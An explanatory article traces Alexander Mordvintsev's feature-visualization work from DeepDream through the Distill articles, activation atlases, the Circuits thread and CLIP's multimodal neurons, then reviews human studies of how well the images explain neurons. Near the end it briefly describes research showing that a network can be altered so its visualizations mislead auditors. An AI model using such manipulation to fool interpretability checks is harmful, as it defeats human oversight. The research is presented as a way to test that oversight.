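# How Alexander Mordvintsev's feature visualization work influenced mechanistic interpretability

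## What did Mordvintsev contribute to DeepDream and feature visualization?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A program makes an image that causes a chosen part of a network to respond strongly, and a person looks at the image to learn what that part responds to. Alexander Mordvintsev, a software engineer at Google, came to the technique through DeepDream, a 2015 program that altered photographs until dogs, birds and pagodas appeared in them. Feature visualization later became an early tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Mordvintsev did not invent the underlying method, which dates from 2009 or earlier. He added a new thing to optimize, several tricks that made the images legible, and the code.

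### Networks, neurons and gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "banana" or "beagle". The image is represented by three numbers for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. Mordvintsev and later researchers did most of their work on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a classifier that Google built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

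Such a classifier consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A neuron, or unit, is one component of a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually replaces a negative total with zero, and outputs the result, called its activation. A high activation means a strong response. An image network applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position of the image, and these copies form a channel. If the neuron responds to curves, the channel is a map of where the curves are. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges, and those in late layers to whole objects.

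Training uses gradients to adjust a classifier's weights so that its answers improve. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the program could change. Each slope is how fast some output rises when that number increases slightly. Feature visualization keeps the trained weights fixed and uses gradients to change the image instead.

If an image has only two pixels, x and y, and a neuron's activation is 3x + 4y, the gradient is (3, 4). Starting from (0, 0), one step of size 0.1 along the gradient leads to (0.3, 0.4), where the activation is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. A second step leads to (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, and without a limit the pixel values and the activation would keep growing. If a rule keeps the length of the vector (x, y) at 1, the image with the highest activation is (0.6, 0.8), which shows the neuron's weights because its pixels are in the same proportion,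 3 to 4. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program has to recompute it at each step, and different starting images can lead to different results.

### The method before 2015

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this procedure activation maximization. They pointed out that searching a collection for the images that most activate a neuron leaves a person guessing what those images have in common and which parts of them matter. So they started from random pixels and followed the gradient to increase the neuron's activation, rescaling the image after each step to keep its length constant. Their networks were small and worked on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12. To their surprise, when they tried nine random starts for a neuron, most led to roughly the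 same pattern.

Four years later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet categories. They looked for the image $I$ that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the score for category $c$ and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. They used the raw score because a classifier's final step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program can then raise the probability of "goose" merely by lowering the scores of everything else.

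In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), also at Oxford, examined how much of a photograph a given layer preserves. They recorded the layer's activations for the photograph, then started from noise and optimized a new image until it produced nearly the same activations. To reduce noise, they penalized total variation, essentially the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. However, a setting that removed spikes from the image also blurred its edges, a problem that recurred in later work.

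In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Miller describes Mordvintsev's great idea as holding the connections fixed and letting the image change. All three of these earlier papers had already done that, so DeepDream's originality must lie elsewhere.

### DeepDream

At Google, Mordvintsev worked on filtering spam and pornography out of search results and studied neural networks as a side project. He described the hidden layers to Miller as "transparent but very, very obscure", meaning that anyone can read the numbers but not what they mean. According to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, a text that accompanies a sale of the early images, he first generated pictures for 1,000 categories with an older classifier, following an earlier paper. DeepDream came out of an experiment in May 2015, when he tried to sharpen a photograph by having a network add detail.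 He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that it "all started as research for me" and that the network "added some details, but not the ones I expected".

The results reached the public in June, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two uses of the method in *Inceptionism*. One was to start with noise and optimize it towards "banana". They reported that this works badly unless the program also keeps the image statistically similar to a natural one, for instance by making neighbouring pixels correlate. The pictures for "dumbbell" came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never processed a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help people find such mistakes. They did not report checking the training photographs, but the suggestion shows that even before DeepDream became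 a craze, they meant the images as a way to inspect a network.

In the other use, which was new, the user supplies a photograph and picks a layer rather than a category or a neuron, and the program amplifies whatever that layer already responds to in the photograph. If a cloud slightly activates neurons that respond to birds, the first step makes the cloud look a little more like a bird. Those neurons then respond more strongly, and the next step increases the resemblance.

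The code, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released on 1 July, makes clear why this happens. Google's notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* maximizes the overall size of a layer's activations, which comes to the same thing as maximizing the sum of their squares:

$$\sum_i a_i^2$$

The slope of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the program pushes each neuron in proportion to its current activation. If two neurons have activations of 5 and 1, the slopes are 10 and 2, and the program pushes the first five times as hard as the second. Maximizing a plain sum of the activations would push both equally.

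Two tricks in the notebook mattered for later work. The first, jitter, shifts the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in either direction, before each step and shifts it back afterwards. This favors patterns that raise activations wherever they fall over those that do so only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid. The second is to work at several scales, called octaves. The program shrinks the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide starts out at about 373. After ten steps at the smallest size, the program separates out the detail it has added, enlarges it, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph, and takes ten more steps. Because a neuron covers a patch of fixed size, patterns made on the small copy end up large in the final picture, and finer ones grow over them.

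In a conversation with Bauman (2025), *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, Mordvintsev called this contribution "quite small" and described it as putting what the research community had already proven into a form the public could use. That is fair to Erhan and Simonyan, but it understates the value of the layer objective and the tricks. In a 2017 timeline, Olah and Mordvintsev credited the 2015 post with introducing both jitter and multiple scales, and marked three later methods as also using jitter. They were crediting their own work, though, and only one of the three methods, Øygard's, came from outside the trio behind the post. The other two were by Mordvintsev and Tyka respectively.

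### From DeepDream to "Feature Visualization"

According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), Google "continued the original line of research behind DeepDream". The main result was *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill that broke the method into its parts and showed how each one affects the image.

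In "Feature Visualization", Mordvintsev and his coauthors first described the objective, the quantity to maximize. It can be the activation of one neuron at one position, a whole channel, or a whole layer (the DeepDream objective), or a category's score before or after the softmax. They used the channel objective for most of their images. Like Simonyan and colleagues, they found that maximizing a category's score before the softmax gives better pictures. They were less sure why, but suggested that it may simply be harder to optimize through the softmax. They also argued that optimization can show what causes a neuron to respond, separate from whatever tends to appear beside it in real photographs.

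Unconstrained optimization, however, fills the image with high-frequency noise. These patterns change sharply from one pixel to the next, and they activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues did not claim to fully understand why this happens, but they thought part of the cause was layers that move across the image several pixels at a time or pool neighbouring values into one. Computing the gradient back through such a layer gives some pixels larger values than their neighbours, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also saw a close relation between the noise and adversarial examples, which are images with small disturbances that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

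Nearly every earlier paper had offered some form of regularization, a constraint that holds the noise back. Olah and colleagues sorted these into three families:

- Frequency penalization punishes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image a little at every step. It removes real edges along with the noise, a fault of blurring that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had also noted.
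- Transformation robustness moves, turns or resizes the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the change can grow. DeepDream's jitter belongs here.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. These are the most lifelike results. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) prefers their colours and overall structure to those of simpler methods, which may scatter pieces of bell pepper about the picture where one would expect a single pepper. But a viewer can no longer tell what came from the network under study and what from the generator.

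The article's advance was to change the coordinates in which gradient ascent takes its steps, without changing the objective. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image are usually similar, but ordinary gradient ascent adjusts each pixel separately. Olah and colleagues instead described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine (the Fourier basis), and scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. They also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training images and chose colour coordinates that vary independently.

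An example with two pixels, p and q, shows the effect. Let p = 2u + v and q = 2u − v, so that u moves both pixels together and v moves them apart. The factor 2 reflects that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Suppose the neuron's activation rises with p and does not depend on q. An ordinary step of 0.1 changes the pixels by (0.1, 0). In the new coordinates the slopes are 2 for u and 1 for v, so the same step changes u by 0.2 and v by 0.1, which changes the pixels by (0.5, 0.3). The second pixel now moves with the first, and the step is smoother. The best possible images are the same, but the program takes a different route towards them and may settle on a different image. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this counts as regularization or only as faster optimization. With other constraints switched off, it seemed to reduce the noise, and they thought the images looked much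 better.

A single optimized image can still mislead. One neuron's image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. To test such readings the article uses a diversity term, which makes several images at once and rewards them for differing. For each image the program computes a table $G$, the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ is active at the same positions:

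$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

It then writes each table out as one long list of numbers and scales the list to length 1. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the scaled lists for images $a$ and $b$, the diversity term is

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

The product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 for two images with the same mixture of textures and 0 for two that share none. The sum counts each pair twice and is negated, so two identical images score −2 and two with no shared textures score 0. The program maximizes this score together with the neuron's activation. For the supposed dog-head neuron, some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For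 another neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. A drawback is that rewarding difference can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

The authors published their settings in full. Unless they noted otherwise, they ran 2,560 steps in the decorrelated coordinates with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program applied these transformations in order:

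1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor picked at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

This method let them show what every channel of InceptionV1 responds to. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, describes how the visualizations progress from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns, parts and finally objects.

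### Who did what

The Distill article *Feature Visualization* lists each author's contributions. It describes the work on coordinates as probably its biggest technical contribution and traces it to Mordvintsev's earlier finding that normalizing the frequencies in the gradient "had a radical effect on visualizing neurons". Mordvintsev had published that technique in a 2016 notebook. It splits the gradient into bands from coarse to fine and evens out their strength so that the fine bands cannot dominate. The notebook's description, copied in *deep-dream-tensorflow*, recommends it for "smooth and colorful visuals at low cost". Olah then recognized that this amounts to optimizing in a different basis, and he and Mordvintsev together tried many ways of representing the image. The article's timeline credits Øygard with an earlier method that also changed the gradient instead of the image, by blurring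 gradients in 2015.

Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term, which Olah refined. The term uses the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. Other groups had sought variety in other ways, such as starting the optimization from various real photographs. Olah drafted most of the text and the first versions of most of the interactive diagrams. Ludwig Schubert built other diagrams and the catalogue of InceptionV1's channels.

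Mordvintsev also wrote the code that all the experiments ran on, and the three authors developed it into Lucid, an open-source library for this kind of research. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the public repository dates from January 2018 and was last changed in February 2023. Because Lucid was public, other researchers could make such images without solving the noise problem again.

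Mordvintsev took the idea of changing coordinates furthest in a 2018 sequel, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018). It pointed out that a program can adjust numbers other than pixels or waves, so long as it can trace slopes back to them. The article credits Mordvintsev with four of its examples: images that turn transparent where the content hardly affects the neuron, images painted by a small second network, textures for three-dimensional objects, and style transfer on networks where it had worked poorly. Mordvintsev's research has since moved to self-organizing systems, notably Neural Cellular Automata, in which simple cells that follow local rules grow and repair patterns. Mordvintsev told Vass, in *CHAPTER III — ORGANISM*, that this was "returning to my roots", after childhood books on cellular automata, and described DeepDream as part of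 an effort to understand deep networks. Mordvintsev's website gives a motive that covers both periods, "I visualize things to understand how they work." But Mordvintsev told Bailey that after three years of research it was still not possible to claim to understand how deep networks worked.

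## How did this work lead to activation atlases, circuits and multimodal neurons?

By the end of 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had made an optimized image for every channel of InceptionV1. Each image suggests what its channel responds to in general, but doesn't show which channels responded to a particular photograph, how those channels affected the network's answer, or how the network computes each channel. Over the next four years, Olah and a changing group of colleagues worked on these problems, first at Google and then at the AI company OpenAI.

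### Semantic dictionaries

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph, each layer produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the channel. A person can see that channel 97 has an activation of 6 at some position, but can't tell from the channel number what the channel detects. Olah and Satyanarayan therefore built what they called a semantic dictionary, which pairs each activation with the optimized image of its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation size. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the top of the list might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

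"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures rather than verbal labels to show what channels detect, because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it. Feature visualization can also show all the channels at one position together, by treating their activations as a direction and optimizing a single image for it. Repeating this at every position turns a photograph into a grid of small pictures.

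"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" combined feature visualization with attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to an output. This made it possible to estimate whether a feature the network had detected, such as floppy ears, affected its answer. Attribution was calculated by multiplying a neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. For example, if a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 towards the "Labrador retriever" score, and a grass neuron has an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.01, their attributions are 2 and 0.1. The floppy-ear neuron therefore contributes twenty times as much, even though the grass neuron has the higher activation.

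This calculation assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation changes, which may not hold in a deep network. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable, and called their interfaces speculative. But they considered attribution sound between adjacent layers, where the relation is essentially linear. Much of the later work on circuits kept to adjacent layers.

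The credits link Mordvintsev more closely to this project than to any of the later ones. He was one of its seven authors, and it began with interface demonstrations he made in 2015, which combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that "many of these ideas have their earliest provenance with Alex." Olah generalized the ideas in early 2017 and added attribution, and he and Ian Johnson coined the term "semantic dictionaries".

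### Activation atlases

A semantic dictionary explains one photograph at a time. Optimizing an image for each neuron separately covers the whole layer, but networks rarely use neurons in isolation. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader less about English than common words do. To find the common combinations, they followed these steps:

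1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1.
2. Pick one random position in each image, away from the edges, and record the activations of all the channels there. In some layers this gives a list of 512 numbers.
3. Use UMAP, an algorithm for reducing dimensions, to place the million lists on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists that fall in each cell.
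5. Optimize one image for each average.

The last step uses the 2017 regularization, but with a different objective. Let $v$ be the average list for a cell and $h$ the activations that the image under construction produces at some position. The usual way to visualize a direction is to maximize the dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Carter and colleagues instead maximized

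$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

which equals the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$. Suppose there are only two channels and the target $v$ is (1, 0). An image that produces (4, 4) has a dot product of 4 and beats one that produces (3, 0), although it activates a channel that the target leaves at zero. With $n = 2$, the first image scores 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the second 3 × 1 = 3, so the image with the right proportions wins. They found this objective helpful, along with a rescaling of the activations, but did not fully understand why the rescaling helped.

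In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads lie near fur, legs and paws, followed by bare ground, then beaches and water. Fruit, people and printed text have their own regions. Some features merge between layers. For example, sand and water are separate in the middle layer, and both support the category "sandbar", while a late layer has cells that combine them.

Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. They estimated which categories each cell supports and compared pairs of similar categories. Among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one looked like the red stitching of a baseball. They concluded that the same detector responds to the stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, InceptionV1's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball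 changed it to "baseball".

They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant category. The patches changed the answer to the intended category in about two in five images, or about half if the team could choose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up part of the original object. Carter and colleagues noted that patches optimized by a program work far more reliably, but theirs are interesting because people thought of them by looking at visualizations. These success rates don't measure how often a person reads an atlas correctly, because the team selected the patches and not every comparison suggested one.

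Mordvintsev's connection to the atlas is mostly indirect. Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments, and Johnson inspired the original idea. The article thanks Mordvintsev only for feedback, but its technique of visualizing combined activations comes from the 2018 project he coauthored.

### Curve detectors and the Circuits thread

Neither semantic dictionaries nor atlases explain how a network computes a feature. By 2020 Olah, Carter and Schubert were at OpenAI, where they and others began the Circuits thread, a series of articles about the weights inside InceptionV1. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), presented three claims as speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand, and that similar features and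 circuits form in different networks. It gave only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

Reading weights requires knowing what they connect. The weights of the first layer are easy to display because they apply directly to red, green and blue. Deeper in the network, a weight of 0.8 between neurons 12 and 300 is uninformative by itself. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) argued that people can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons, and that an optimized image is a more memorable and informative label for a neuron than its number. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described feature visualizations as "essentially automatic variable names for neurons". They also said they were applying many of the methods from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to weights instead of activations.

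A name is useful only if it is correct, so the team examined one group of neurons closely. In an early layer of InceptionV1, some neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Optimizing an image for one of them reliably produces curves.
2. The ImageNet images with the highest activations contain curves at the expected angle, and those with moderate activations contain less perfect ones.
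3. Curves drawn by a program activate the neurons near the expected angle. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
4. As a photograph rotates, one neuron's activation fades and that of the neuron for the next angle rises.
5. The weights leading into the neurons form a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use their output respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
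7. A person can set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

Only the first of the seven arguments depends on Mordvintsev's line of work. Many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons show clocks, so photographs alone don't show whether it responds to clocks or to their curved rims. An optimized image contains only what the program added to raise the activation, and here it added curves. Olah and colleagues therefore wrote that this argument "establishes a causal link". But it covers only the strongest responses. A neuron could also respond weakly to something else, so they added dataset examples and drawings. They conceded that even all seven arguments together do not rule out a rare second use.

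The fifth argument is based on a circuit in which the curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each earlier detector to each later one. If the two respond to curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the curve, and those around it are near zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore adds up evidence that a small piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point along the arc. If the earlier detector responds to curves at the opposite angle, its weights along the arc are negative.

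In a simplified version, the arc covers five of the 25 positions, with weights of +1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. If the image contains the right curve, the matching detector might have an activation of 2 at each of the five positions, for a total of 10. If the opposite detector has those activations instead, the total is −10, and the later neuron outputs zero. Other detectors in the family have almost the same weights, rotated to match their angles, so understanding one explains most of the others.

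The real connection is slightly less direct, because many of these neurons receive their input through an intermediate layer with fewer channels. The team multiplied the weights on both sides of that layer, ignoring the operation in between that sets negative values to zero. Voss and colleagues gave an example where such shortcuts mislead. Some neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture raises their activation in one context and lowers it in another, so the multiplied weights cancel out and wrongly suggest that it has no effect.

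Rebuilding the circuit is a stricter test, since it does not depend on anyone's reading of an image. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand and compared its curve neurons with those of InceptionV1. The two sets responded in roughly the same way to drawn curves of many angles and radii, though the hand-built neurons handled colours and textures less well. Olah reported that when the team removed a neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. By Olah's count, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well".

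Studying neurons one by one missed some curve detectors, leaving gaps between the angles that the known neurons covered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. This small auxiliary network splits the layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found more curve detectors, which filled several of the gaps. One neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles split mainly into two features that each respond to one angle and a third that still responds to both. The third feature weakened when Gorton pushed the autoencoder harder to use few features at once. Gorton called this a very early report and did not systematically test how general the pattern is. To see what each feature responded to, Gorton used dataset examples and the 2017 feature visualization method.

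In the first Circuits article, Olah and colleagues wrote that all their work on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev, whose early explorations "paved pathways we still follow". They also printed a DeepDream image and recalled that it had sparked a great deal of excitement. However, the study of weights was their own work, which Olah began in 2018 and Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended. Mordvintsev did not co-author the article.

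### Multimodal neurons

In 2021 the group studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images and text from the internet to match pictures with their captions. According to OpenAI, the older techniques could be applied directly to CLIP, and the group mainly used feature visualization and dataset examples. The best-known result is a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider", and the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing. The researchers called such neurons multimodal. By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to human faces in photographs hardly responds to drawn faces or text.

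According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Michael Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at dataset examples, not through visualization. Visualization did reveal details of other neurons. One of the first visualizations of a neuron tied to South Africa contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers then learned was the name of a South African television drama.

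Neurons like these are hard to visualize, because a single optimized image tends to mix the spider, the mask and the lettering or to show only one of them. Goh's solution, faceted feature visualization, lets the researcher choose a theme such as faces, text, logos or architecture. The researcher collects images of the theme and trains a simple classifier, a linear probe, to tell them from ordinary images by the activations of an earlier layer. The probe's weights $w$ show which of that layer's neurons go with the theme. As *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives it, the program then maximizes

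$$f(g(x)) + w^T \left( g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x)) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ the earlier layer's activations, and $f(g(x))$ the activation of the neuron under study. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\nabla f$ lists the slope of that neuron's activation with respect to each activation in the earlier layer. The product in the brackets is therefore activation times slope, the same estimate of contribution as in the 2018 work on attribution.

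Without the slopes, the program could fill the picture with lettering that has nothing to do with Spider-Man. Suppose two neurons in the earlier layer respond to lettering, each with an activation of 4 and a probe weight of 1. The first raises the Spider-Man neuron's activation with a slope of 0.5, and the second has no effect on it. Rewarding their activations alone would add 4 for each, but multiplying by the slopes adds 2 for the first and nothing for the second. For neurons that respond to emotions, the "face" theme brought out matching expressions, such as smiling or crying.

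The researchers also used CLIP's response to written words to fool it. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI reported that writing the string on a photograph of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers printed a word or string eight times on each image. "Trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" for 95.4% of the images, and "$$$" made it choose "piggy bank" for 36.4%. They had found both attacks by searching for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. As with the baseball, they identified a possible mistake by studying neurons, then confirmed it with an experiment. But CLIP had to choose a single category for an image containing both an object and a word, so the result does not show that it no longer recognized the object.

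It is less certain how much of CLIP the images explain. The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from one layer to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). They had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why. CLIP can often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city, so some of the model's knowledge must lie in combinations of neurons. Later work studied how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) traced each neuron's effect through the model's later attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image. They found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and they described the neurons in words.

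The researchers compared their finding to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Sheridan Feucht found the comparison "a little bit weird" in a comment in *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024). Feucht pointed out that CLIP has to link images to high-level meanings to match captions, and that the evidence for the brain cells is contested. Feucht was surprised, though, that single neurons carry some of these features.

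Published credits differ on who originated the diversity technique behind faceted visualization. Goh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Olah "developed diversity feature visualization", which Goh then used to create the faceted kind. *Feature Visualization*, which Olah co-wrote in 2017, credits Mordvintsev with introducing the diversity term and Olah with refining it. Mordvintsev probably did introduce it, because the 2017 credit is more specific and closer to the events, and the 2021 list covers only work by Goh and colleagues. They cited both the 2015 post on DeepDream and the 2017 article, but did not include Mordvintsev in their acknowledgements.

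## How reliable are the images, and why are they still used?

Once Lucid was public, the method spread well beyond Olah's group. In 2020 OpenAI opened OpenAI Microscope, a website with optimized images for the neurons of several well-known vision models. Lucent ported Lucid to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used Xplique, another library that builds on Lucid.

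Neuroscientists also optimize images to find out what brain regions respond to. They train a network to predict a region's activity from an image, then change the image to raise the prediction. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) cite projects of this kind from 2019 and 2021. Most relied on a generator trained on real pictures, so a face could appear in the result because of the generator and not because the region responds to faces. Bladon and Bent trace the technique to Erhan and Simonyan as well as to the 2017 article, so Mordvintsev deserves only part of the credit for its use here.

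### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

The main argument for optimizing an image instead of searching for one is that an optimized image should show what causes a channel to respond. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose strongest dataset examples all show a dog with a tennis ball. Those photographs don't show whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both, but an optimized image should. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeated this claim when they applied the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

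If optimized images show what a neuron responds to, people who have seen them should be good at predicting what the neuron does. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this for neurons inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either optimized with the 2017 method or taken from ImageNet.

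In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs, and it fell to 64% and 73% when participants saw only one reference image. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels picked for their clear images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant, so selective publication of attractive images does not explain much.

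The optimized images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs. But this task does not test the claim about causes. If dogs and tennis balls usually appear together, a participant can pick the right photograph by looking for the ball, even if the channel responds only to the dog.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding part of it. In one copy the patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to dogs should choose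 the copy in which the dog is still visible.

The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and the main results come from 50 people in each of five conditions:

- With no reference images, accuracy was 60%.
- With nine optimized images, it was 67%.
- With nine photographs, with five photographs and four optimized images, or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, it was between 66% and 67%.

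Only the condition without images differed significantly from the others. Two of the authors took the test and did just 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63% without any reference images. Optimized images thus helped a little, but the test did not show the advantage over photographs that the causal argument predicts. A finer test might still find a difference, because a patch of fixed size cannot hide an eye and leave the rest of the face visible.

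Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which Mordvintsev and his coauthors had tuned their method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks with more than 1,900 crowdworkers. Photographs helped more than optimized images for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two networks, they also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs in the question with ones from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This result is the most damaging, because a neuron's activation is usually far below its maximum. The optimized images may have performed poorly partly because the team adapted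 only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term to each network, and not the rest of the 2017 recipe.

### Images that misrepresent the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images show something unrelated to its normal behaviour, while barely changing its accuracy on photographs. Such images would mislead an outside auditor who relied on them. The researchers considered this attack unlikely in most settings and used it mainly to motivate a check on unaltered networks.

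For that check they made optimized images for the categories of InceptionV1 and compared, layer by layer, the activations from these images with those from photographs. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same category and 0 the value for photographs of different categories. Suppose that in one layer the correlation is 0.5 for two cat photographs, 0.3 for photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 for a cat photograph and the optimized cat image. The optimized image then scores (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

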